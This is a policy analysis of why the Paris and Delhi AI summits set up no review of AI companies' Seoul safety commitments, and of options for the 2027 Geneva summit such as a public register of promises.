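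The retained team is therefore the best of the four, mainly because its membership is still undecided. Governments could give the United States and China equal standing from the start, and companies could take part without voting on their own record. The team could pay the OECD for clerical help, ask the institutes to test particular claims, and send its findings to the UN for countries outside the core group. Its weakness is that it does not exist yet, and it would have no authority until someone persuaded the signatories to agree to it.

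### What Switzerland has planned

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the exhibition centre where the UN Dialogue first met. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities on the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) page are AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Switzerland's Federal Council has put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti in charge of overall coordination. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting many governments to pay for and stick with a joint project.

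The Swiss Federal Council has ruled that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results. This matters because a summit's sponsors could include companies whose promises it would be checking.

Neither the Council's announcement of 12 August 2026 nor the summit page published two days later mentions a review of earlier promises. The closest statement is the Council's aim of developing "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect beyond the summit. That describes new projects, which every host so far has produced.

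Swiss officials had said a little more in May. The Federal Office of Communications, which was then helping to prepare the summit, said Switzerland wanted continuity for the results of the series and was considering how to institutionalise it without duplicating the UN's work. It announced no plan.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told the UN Dialogue on 6 July that AI governance had to be operational, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Two days later he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The remarks differ in emphasis but are compatible, since a public list of promises with half a dozen staff would be both minimal and operational. Supporters of a register would do well to present it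 to him in those terms.

Outsiders can start before the official programme. The Road to Geneva events, held in the months before the summit, will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisers can announce their own on the summit's website. A research group could use one to publish a draft assessment of the 20 Seoul signatories and invite each company to correct it. If that went well, Gianotti could show ministers a finished assessment, which is usually easier than asking them to approve an idea. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promised to hold regular calls from spring 2026 to give the Swiss hosts recommendations, which gives it a similar opportunity.

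### A public register of promises

The most specific requests to the Swiss hosts have come from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. After the Delhi summit, the two organisations recommended in GNI's *From Delhi to Geneva* that organisers evaluate progress on past commitments as well as announce new ones. They also asked how governments will choose hosts and coordinate agendas, and how the summits will fit with the UN Dialogue. Velasco and colleagues identified much the same gaps.

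On 6 May 2026 the two groups held an online workshop with the Swiss communications office. More than 65 people took part, in regional groups covering Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. The organisers' account, the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), describes three basic elements of accountability: a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews midway between summits, and some form of independent monitoring.

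Participants discussed several models. One was the traffic-light tracking associated with the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records. Another was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which gets governments and companies to disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals. The North American group liked the idea of a scheme based on the GNI's, with named members and annual reviews, but accepted that a simple tracker might be a more achievable start.

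The Asian group had the most practical suggestion. Anyone proposing a session at the summit would have to state who would be responsible for any commitment made there and how someone would review it. The Swiss could easily adopt this, since a host already controls the programme and could add two boxes to the application form. A company planning to announce a vague pledge on stage would have to fill them in or give up the slot. The rule would not cover promises from earlier summits, so the register would still need a separate entry for each Seoul clause.

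A broad register could also make the Seoul commitments hard to find. The workshop's first priority was human rights, and participants wanted more attention to present harms such as biometric surveillance and data centres' water use. The Latin American group asked for enforceable language on subjects including digital sovereignty and supply chains. All of these may belong in the register, but a reader looking for IBM's missing framework should not have to search through 300 pledges on other subjects. Dividing the register into two lists, based on Velasco and colleagues' tracks, would avoid this.

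Participants wanted no new bureaucracy, and the workshop account names nobody to keep the register, though someone would still have to update it between summits. The Swiss office helped host the workshop and listened to the suggestions but did not commit to any of them.

### The handover to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with it, as Swissinfo (2026) reported. The UAE will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026), though the Swiss announcements from August do not mention a co-chair. Together with India, the two countries could form the troika that Velasco and colleagues wanted, and they could start meeting without anyone else's permission.

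The timing of the handover is also awkward because two of the Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are Emirati, and none is Swiss. If Switzerland leaves the decision on independent record-keeping to the next host, the Emirati government will have to decide whether to invite scrutiny of two companies from its own country.

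## Why Paris adopted none of these proposals

The Paris summit was the natural occasion to check the Seoul commitments, since the companies' safety frameworks were due on its opening day, 10 February 2025. The closing statement mentions those commitments once. In the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They do not say whether the companies had kept the commitments, and they set no date for checking.

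The last paragraph comes closest to a review. In it, the signatories look forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics and two other conferences "to follow up on our commitments". They presumably mean their own commitments as governments, and they don't assign a task to any of these events.

### The stocktake that France announced

France nominally adopted one of the proposals. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers described the summit as an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the leading AI companies, but they did not specify who would do this or what it would produce.

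Hersey reported that speakers on the summit's first day discussed how companies had responded to the Seoul commitments. Lisa Soder of Interface, a digital policy organisation, complained that the new documents contained a lot of language such as "we may decide". She wanted governments to build their own expertise and thought it important to consider writing the commitments into law.

Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at Cohere, which had signed the commitments, said that the company's response centred on privacy, security and the effects of AI in different languages, whereas others concentrated on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". She questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, and wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the companies' answers. She had a point, because a document about data privacy is hard to compare with one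 about biological weapons. But the companies had promised frameworks focused on severe risks, so Cohere was partly responsible for the difficulty.

Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish developer Silo AI, thought voluntary commitments might bridge the gap between practice and legislation, but said they also added another layer of complexity for developers. Hooker did like that the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire standardised some of the questions.

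Nobody seems to have turned this discussion into findings, and no French government page appears to show which companies met the deadline. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that owed a framework. That is slightly too sweeping, given Hooker's appearance, but largely right, because no company had to answer for its record.

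#### What happened around the summit

The OECD's Hiroshima reporting platform came closest to an accountability mechanism. It opened the week before the summit, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already agreed to file reports by 15 April. Companies also presented their safety frameworks at events in Paris hotels, and Partnership on AI held an event days before the summit. *The AI Action Summit*, from Partnership on AI, described the wider task as working out how scattered efforts on auditing, standards, disclosures and evaluations fit together. None of these events made anyone responsible for judging whether the Seoul signatories had kept their commitments.

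In a post on 7 February, OpenAI (2025) reported on its own work since Seoul, including safety reports on five models and tests of two models by the British and American institutes. The post linked to a longer report prepared for the summit and promised a new version of OpenAI's safety framework later that year. It also mistakenly described OpenAI as a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which is an agreement between governments. An assessor would probably have caught this error.

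OpenAI arrived with an answer ready, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because he thought it had done too little to prepare for safety threats. Both facts count against the idea that companies kept the subject off the agenda, but neither proves that they would have welcomed an independent review, which is riskier for a company than a report it writes itself.

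### A text that did not change

The best evidence about the negotiations is a leaked draft of the statement, dated 30 January 2025. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed it in full the week before the summit. The draft already contained the sentence that notes the voluntary commitments, word for word. It included neither the risk thresholds on which the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals by then nor any plan to work on them later. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, thought the draft offered "effectively nothing except for platitudes".

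After the summit, Transformer reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the final statement was identical to this draft. So if the text ever included a review of the commitments, somebody had removed it by the end of January.

The best-known outside proposals also probably came too late to change the statement. GovAI published its article only about ten days before the date on the draft. The Future of Life Institute addressed its recommendations to President Macron and Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for the summit, but the published version is dated 6 February, a week after the draft.

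The report card on companies' promises had a much better chance of adoption because it came out of a consultation that, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, ran in partnership with the summit. The organisers therefore had an official way to hear of the idea but, as far as the draft shows, did nothing with it.

Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, told Transformer that the draft's planned observatory for AI's energy use was an "important step forward" and in line with the consultation, and called a new platform for public-interest AI "promising". But Moës also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. The final statement kept the same wording, so this assessment applies to it too. The statement does worse on the consultation's other ideas, as it includes neither the experts' report card nor the global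 or European ethics committee that had been popular with the public.

### The case for a wider agenda

France presented its wider agenda as a continuation of earlier safety work. In the press kit, the organisers argued that Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus about risk and that the next steps were open technical tools and common standards. They called safety and security "central to trust".

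The organisers also complained, reasonably, that many countries were missing from earlier talks. By their count, seven countries took part in the major international AI initiatives, and 119 were in none of them. Many emerging and developing countries wanted access to AI services and the skills to use them, without depending on a few foreign companies. The organisers also worried about energy, citing forecasts that the AI industry would need ten times as much in 2026 as in 2023.

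France accordingly invited almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society, and made India co-chair. Bletchley had brought together 28 countries and the EU. More than 700 participants had worked on the Paris programme since the summer of 2024, in five groups:

| Theme | What the organisers planned | What the closing statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | A global platform for shared data, tools and projects | The platform's launch |
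| Future of work | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs | Support for the network |
| Innovation and culture | Wider use of AI, fair treatment of creators, and a more sustainable industry | A first summit discussion of AI and energy, and an energy observatory |
| Global governance | A shared framework that includes more countries | A renewed commitment to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel |
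| Trusted AI | Open safety tools, work on standards, and a stocktake of company commitments | A note of the commitments, and a promise to keep addressing risks to reliable information |

Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, made a good case for the summit in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. He had attended many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and thought the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. Paris produced Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. According to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025), the foundation had $400 million in initial funding from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several charitable foundations, among others.

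The crowded agenda is a weak explanation for leaving out a review altogether. It certainly left less attention for company promises, but the same was true of the other four themes, and the statement still included a project or a named process for each. Adding a review of 20 companies would have taken perhaps one more sentence.

The organisers acknowledged the problem in the press kit, writing that AI companies faced strict demands on paper but loose accountability in practice, "due to the lack of competent control institutions". Their answer was to coordinate the many existing initiatives and bring more countries into them. This might eventually have produced a body able to check companies' promises, but it did not address the frameworks due that week.

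Access Now, a digital rights group, was less impressed than Bracken. It welcomed Current AI, but in *AI Action Summit* it called the statement well intentioned and "devoid of tangible action due to current geopolitics". It also regretted that few civil society organisations, especially from outside the West, were invited to the official event, while technology companies featured prominently. Groups that might have pressed companies about their promises were therefore poorly represented.

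At the summit, France launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, which Access Now criticised as non-binding and lacking any financial commitment. Sustainability was one of the hosts' priorities, yet they attached no accountability to their new promises on it. A dislike of AI safety therefore cannot be the whole reason Paris left the Seoul promises unchecked.

### A host with something to sell

The French foreign ministry announced in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that Paris would become the "capital of the world" for AI during the summit. The organisers' press kit has four pages on France's AI industry before the summit's aims, and lists Mistral AI among the world's "top champions". Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and other AI projects. Transformer complained of endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups, and noted that a former French digital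 minister, Cédric O, had co-founded Mistral.

Mistral had no published safety framework, which gave the hosts a motive to avoid a review. But no known document or witness shows that they dropped a review to protect Mistral, and they had announced a stocktake in the same press kit that praised the company. The investment drive is better evidence of where the organisers put their effort than that they decided to shield one firm.

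The evidence about the organisers' view of severe risks is stronger. According to Transformer, Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" before the summit and said there was no evidence for them. Campos and Touzet saw banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit and wrote about it for RUSI, heard the same message in the opening address and found discussion of the new International AI Safety Report "relegated to a back room".

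The Seoul commitments are almost entirely about severe risks. An organiser who considered those risks fanciful had little reason to use stage time to check whether companies had prepared for them. This is the best-supported explanation because the statements came from the person in charge, predate the summit, and fit a draft that barely mentioned risk.

This explanation does not fit everyone on the French side. Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for trusted AI, led the group whose programme included the stocktake. His part of the press kit also included a promise to work on "serious risks that could result from malicious use". Some of the organisers evidently took the subject more seriously than the slogan in the hall suggested, but they did not get it into the statement.

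### The American and British refusals

The Trump administration took office three weeks before the summit. It soon rescinded an executive order by President Biden meant to strengthen safety checks on AI, as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) recounts. Vice President JD Vance told leaders in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and wanted to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

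Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection. Vance did not stay for the closing address, in which Macron agreed about cutting red tape but said regulation was needed to ensure trust in AI, according to DW.

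The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign the statement, as the Law Gazette noted. Press reports supply three:

- The administration disliked the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to The Times' *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*.
- An official from a country that signed, who was present for the talks, said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. This account appears in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.
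- An earlier Times report, cited by RUSI, had the Americans insisting that the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

These accounts are second-hand but compatible, and none involves checking what companies had promised. The final statement still refers to the UN and the environment, so France seems to have refused two of the three reported conditions. The third required no change, since the draft already omitted existential risk.

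The new administration is therefore a good explanation for the missing American signature but not for the missing review. Axios reported that officials had drafted the statement with input from the Biden administration. Its title was "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which an organiser trying to please Trump would surely have changed first. France may still have softened the safety passages in January because it expected trouble from him.

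American opposition would still have weakened any review, because 11 of the 20 signatory companies are American. But the other nine are based in Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments all signed the Paris statement. Those governments could have agreed to review their own companies without waiting for the United States.

#### What Britain objected to

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. According to the BBC report *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it objected that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

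Campos and Touzet suggest that Britain may have wanted to defend the work begun at Bletchley. Some evidence supports this. The Times reported that on the summit's first day the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Britain would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies.

However, a person close to the British government described the wording as "too restrictive", nearly the opposite of the official complaint. Before the summit, Bradley had advised that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the United States did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

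The official explanation would be more convincing if British officials had named a clause they wanted to add. They could also have marked the overdue frameworks on their own list of Seoul signatories, whether or not France cooperated.

According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, four more countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration were missing from the Paris statement: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Their absence is weak evidence of an objection, and nobody seems to have reported that any of them held out for tougher commitments.

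### Which proposals reached the negotiators

"Paris rejected accountability" is a tempting summary, but it implies that governments had proposals in front of them and said no. The public record shows something less dramatic:

| Proposal | How far it got | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Common risk thresholds | Ministers had set themselves the task in Seoul | Missing from the draft of 30 January |
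| Company reports | The OECD launched them separately, for the G7 code of conduct | The statement mentions the G7 process but gives the reports no role |
| Public stocktake | The organisers announced one | A discussion took place, with no published findings |
| Report card | It came out of the summit's own consultation | Missing from the draft |
| Early collection of frameworks | The Future of Life Institute wrote to Macron and Bouverot | Its published letter is later than the draft |
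| A lasting team to follow up promises | Velasco and colleagues published their memo in January | No sign that negotiators considered it |
| Peer review of signatories | No known proposal to the summit | None |
| Delisting | No known proposal to the summit | None |

The first five proposals reached governments or the French organisers, but may not have reached the diplomats who negotiated the statement. There is no public evidence that any delegation argued for one of them and lost, though the talks were private and a delegation may have tried without anyone reporting it. Peer review and delisting were hardly candidates.

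Most of the responsibility for the first five therefore lies with the hosts, who controlled the programme and circulated the draft, but the other governments share some of it. France's steering committee included representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions and met five times before the summit. More than 20 governments took part in the working group on trust, alongside about 30 companies and 50 civil society organisations. Any of those governments could have asked for a sentence stating who would check the frameworks and when, but none is known to have done so.

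## Why Delhi adopted none of these proposals

India had much more warning than France. By the time the Delhi summit opened in February 2026, some Seoul signatories were a year late with their safety frameworks, and the Midas Project and METR had published counts showing which ones. Jeanmaire and colleagues had recommended using India's summit to verify the earlier safety commitments. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI, as The Wire reported.

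### What the governments endorsed

The Delhi declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under each, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a new platform, charter or set of principles. In the copy published by the Indian Embassy in Belgrade, the word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. The signatories set no dates, ask nobody for a report and plan no review. They end by looking forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions", but don't assign those actions to anyone. They also don't mention the Geneva summit, although Switzerland announced it that same week.

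Published counts of the signatories vary, mostly because countries kept joining. When the declaration came out on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number on the embassy's list, and Costa Rica and Guatemala brought it to 91. This is the official total, also published in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026), and it consists of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues list 92 countries plus the two organisations, three more than the official figure.

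The signatories of the Delhi declaration include the United States, China, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, the six countries where the companies that made the Seoul commitments have their headquarters. It was the first summit text all six had signed since the companies made those commitments, because China did not sign the Seoul declaration and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. One sentence in the Delhi declaration could therefore have committed all six governments to asking their own companies what they had done to meet the commitments.

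At Delhi, the governments did not mention the Seoul commitments, which they had at least noted in Paris. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in Delhi's. The Indian working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the Delhi declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The "Trusted AI Commons" that the signatories recognise is probably the same project under a new name.

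### What the companies promised

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names eleven of the thirteen companies. Four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket), and the other seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) had signed in Seoul.

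The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregate statistics on how people use the companies' AI systems. Governments could use these to study how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). They also decide how much detail to give. A company could meet the commitment with a chart showing that a third of its users ask for help with writing, or with figures by country and occupation.

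The second commitment is very hard to break because it promises only "efforts to ensure effectiveness" in different languages, cultures and practical uses, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Companies and governments would work together on data, tests and expertise for underrepresented languages, with "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods.

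Outsiders also can't easily tell whether such tests are any good. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health test that a company translates from English into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is far more common in India than in most Western countries, so the translated test might leave out the questions that Indian patients have. The company could report a good score and still have a poor product. Bhatia and colleagues consider the commitment "a massive step forward", but they want independent evaluators and detailed results published regularly to keep it from becoming a box-ticking exercise.

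#### A date and a reporting channel

According to the Asia Group, a consultancy, the companies are to publish their usage statistics "by the next AI Summit" and are expected to report progress through established channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima framework. Neither Fortune nor Singh and colleagues mention these details. If the Asia Group is right, Delhi did use two of the proposed remedies, a deadline and regular reports, but only for its own new promises.

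They would be fairly weak versions of both. The Seoul companies had also promised something by the next summit, but nobody was assigned to check when it came. The OECD does not verify the Hiroshima reports, and by the end of November 2026 Meta had never filed one. The Delhi companies also have no assessor and face no consequences if they publish nothing by June 2027.

Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the company commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks. Seven companies that had promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds therefore signed the Delhi commitments without having to account for their earlier promise.

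The omission is odd, because these seven would have found a simple review fairly easy. By METR's count, all of them had published safety frameworks. Only a stricter review would have been awkward, particularly for Meta, which the Midas Project had faulted, and for Cohere, whose framework mostly covers less severe risks.

As in Paris, much of the discussion of severe risk took place outside the main programme. A few hours after Vaishnaw's announcement, AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety, held an evening event at the Imperial Hotel. Co-founder Cyrus Hodes welcomed the new commitments but said they "do not yet address the hard questions", according to New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors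 "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

### The text was ready nine days early

A revised draft of the declaration was circulating in Brussels on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. This draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the version that governments endorsed only in small corrections and the list of names. On 13 February the Council sent the text to EU delegations so that the European Commission could endorse it in Delhi. Any government that wanted to add a review after that would have had to reopen a text that others were already approving.

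Fortune reported that people widely expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday. Since the wording had hardly changed, the hosts probably spent the extra time collecting endorsements. Vaishnaw expected at least 70 on Friday and had 88 a day later.

The draft rules out a last-minute deletion during the summit as the explanation for the missing mechanism, but not an earlier deletion. The draft was already a revision, and its predecessors are not public, so India or another government could have removed a review in January without any public sign of it.

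### India's own priorities

According to Singh and colleagues, the main questions at India's summit were how AI could reach "the last mile", who controls the resources needed to build it, and whether its rules would suit developing countries. These are good questions for a country with 22 official languages and more than a billion people, most of whom have more immediate worries than whether an AI model crosses a risk threshold. Rumman Chowdhury of the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence liked the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it.

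This largely explains why the Seoul commitments disappeared from the declaration. They were promises about severe risks, made by companies from other countries at a summit whose main declaration India had not signed.

It explains much less about the absence of any follow-up, because India did not provide for follow-up on its own priorities either. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is about giving more countries access to computing power, data and models, covers the summit's central theme. It is voluntary, and by Singh and colleagues' count only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, little more than a quarter of the number behind the declaration. The other signatories only took note of it. If a government that endorsed the charter does nothing to widen access, the declaration provides no occasion for anyone to ask why.

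The same is true of the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy. Singh and colleagues warn that it could become "an unreliable archive" without a permanent institution and stable funding. Their assessment is not hostile, since they work at Carnegie India, which helped develop the Commons.

### A text for Washington and Beijing

India also wanted as many signatures as possible. New India Samachar reported the 91 endorsements alongside a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who had taken a responsible-AI pledge in 24 hours. The Asia Group argues that the preference for non-binding frameworks "lowered barriers" for countries to join. Non-binding terms also drew in the United States and the United Kingdom, the two most prominent countries that had not signed in Paris.

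The wording fits this explanation remarkably well. Press reports from 2025 listed several things in the Paris statement that the Americans disliked or did not want mentioned:

| Reported American objection in 2025 | Paris statement | Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The words "inclusive and sustainable" | In the title | Neither word appears |
| Any mention of the United Nations | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
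| AI's environmental impact | Mentioned | Only demands on energy and natural resources, and the need for efficiency |
| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it "particularly striking" that the declaration doesn't mention the UN's scientific panel on AI or the Global Dialogue, which was due to meet for the first time five months later. The signatories do twice promise to respect national sovereignty or national laws. The text is very similar to what a drafter would have written to get the American signature.

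But the match is circumstantial, and no known account of the negotiations shows that India gave up a review to please Washington. None of the reported objections from 2025 was about checking whether companies had kept their promises. Indian officials may have dropped a review because they guessed that the Americans would refuse, or they may never have considered one.

China's role is even less clear. It endorsed the declaration, but Perrigo found it "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. China is not publicly known to have supported or opposed any form of follow-up.

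Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and was weak on national security. But in 2026 it signed the Delhi declaration, which contains less on global governance and, on security, states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A lack of practical clarity was therefore probably not Britain's main reason for refusing in 2025.

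### What Kratsios rejected

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, explained its position in a speech that the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments to avoid international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

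His main argument against safety policy was economic. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" inhibits competition, protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. This is a reasonable worry about expensive rules, since a large company can afford more lawyers than a start-up in Bengaluru. But it is a poor objection to reviewing the Seoul commitments, because most of the signatories are large, established companies, and a start-up that never signed would have nothing to report.

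Kratsios called "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" necessary for earning the public's trust in AI, and described the administration's work with legislators on a national framework. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes from his speech and the American endorsement that Washington, though opposed to binding international rules and new international bodies, may be open to voluntary cooperation.

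The administration's later conduct supports that reading. In December 2026 it agreed with six companies on dates for hiring outside auditors under the White House accord, so it seems to accept deadlines and checks, though it objects to an international body running them. That objection would be a serious obstacle to a permanent secretariat with powers over companies, but much less of one to a stocktake in which the US government itself reported on American companies.

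Kratsios gave the speech on 20 February, ten days after the near-final draft, so it did not cause the omission. But he said the administration had rejected global governance "many times" before, so India knew the American position when it was drafting. The speech is therefore better evidence of what India expected from Washington than of anything the Americans did to the text.

### Guests with money to invest

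Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years. Fortune reported that the summit often felt "more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering", and Perrigo, Brookings and the civil society organisers quoted below made much the same comparison. Perrigo described the heads of the AI companies as "in dealmaking mode".

The largest investors, though, were not Seoul signatories:

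| Company | Announcement | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | No |
| Adani Group | $100 billion by 2035 | No |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 | Yes |
| Google | $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam | Yes |
| OpenAI | First customer of a new data-centre business at Tata Consultancy Services | Yes |
| Anthropic | New office in Bengaluru | Yes |

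A review of the Seoul commitments would not have affected Reliance or Adani directly, although Adani builds data centres with Google and Microsoft. According to The Asia Group, Microsoft and Google were also restating earlier plans. The two companies would probably not have abandoned projects of that size because of a short, awkward public session.

Prestige is a more convincing motive than money. The best-known image of the summit is a group photograph of Modi with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other executives. Kumar reports that it followed the announcement of the new commitments. These gave the minister a success to announce in front of his guests, when a list of the promises companies had already broken would have spoiled the occasion.

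There is no direct evidence that any company asked India to leave the Seoul commitments alone. France may have wanted to protect Mistral, which had signed them, but no Indian company had signed, so India lacked that motive.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that there is no "forcing function" for a global conversation because companies develop the most advanced systems almost entirely in the United States and, to some extent, China. Most of the 91 signatories could not have made OpenAI do anything. But a public review requires much less leverage. India could have published a list of missing frameworks from the companies' websites alone.

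### Civil society outside the room

The groups most likely to ask about broken promises had more access in Delhi than at any earlier summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes expert groups, officially recognised events before the summit, and civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, who work for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), held a side event that drew more than 400 people.

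They found that all this participation had little connection with the decisions. They write that the government had granted civil society its place without negotiating what that place would be. Civil society was shut out on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Perrigo reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke that day to a hall more than half empty, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons.

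Better access to the hall would not have changed the declaration, which had been almost final for nine days. Groups that wanted a review had to reach the officials who wrote the drafts, and Hickok and colleagues say there was no defined route from outside contributions to official outcomes. It is also unclear how many of these groups would have prioritized the Seoul commitments. Hickok and colleagues put more emphasis on human rights and the influence of the Global Majority (the countries where most of the world's people live), though they also want a way to track the commitments from all the summits, including Seoul's.

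### Should anyone have expected more?

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, makes the best case for the hosts. It points out that earlier summits were not set up to produce binding international standards either. They produced practical things, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and money from charitable foundations in Paris, and Delhi followed the same model. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise the declaration for having no enforcement, because the summit was not meant to create binding rules.

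Having many countries sign is also valuable in itself. Singh and colleagues argue that Delhi showed a developing country could set the terms of a major discussion about technology and win wide support. A government that has joined a weak agreement is at least present when others propose a stronger one. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

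Hickok and colleagues reply that the summits have an "accountability deficit". They argue that the commitments risk becoming "performative" without formal monitoring, and that nothing tracks them from one summit to the next. They link this to the lack of a secretariat and of any open procedure for choosing hosts. Civil society groups have to react to each new host's plans, which makes it hard to press the same point for several years.

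The declaration's supporters can fairly say that 91 signatories would never have accepted penalties, but the reply to this defence is stronger, because most reformers were not asking for penalties. A stocktake or a public register would not bind anyone. It would be a practical product, like the ones DFRLab credits to earlier summits, and much cheaper than a safety institute. Supporters have a harder time explaining why the signatories could not have asked for a list of what companies had done.

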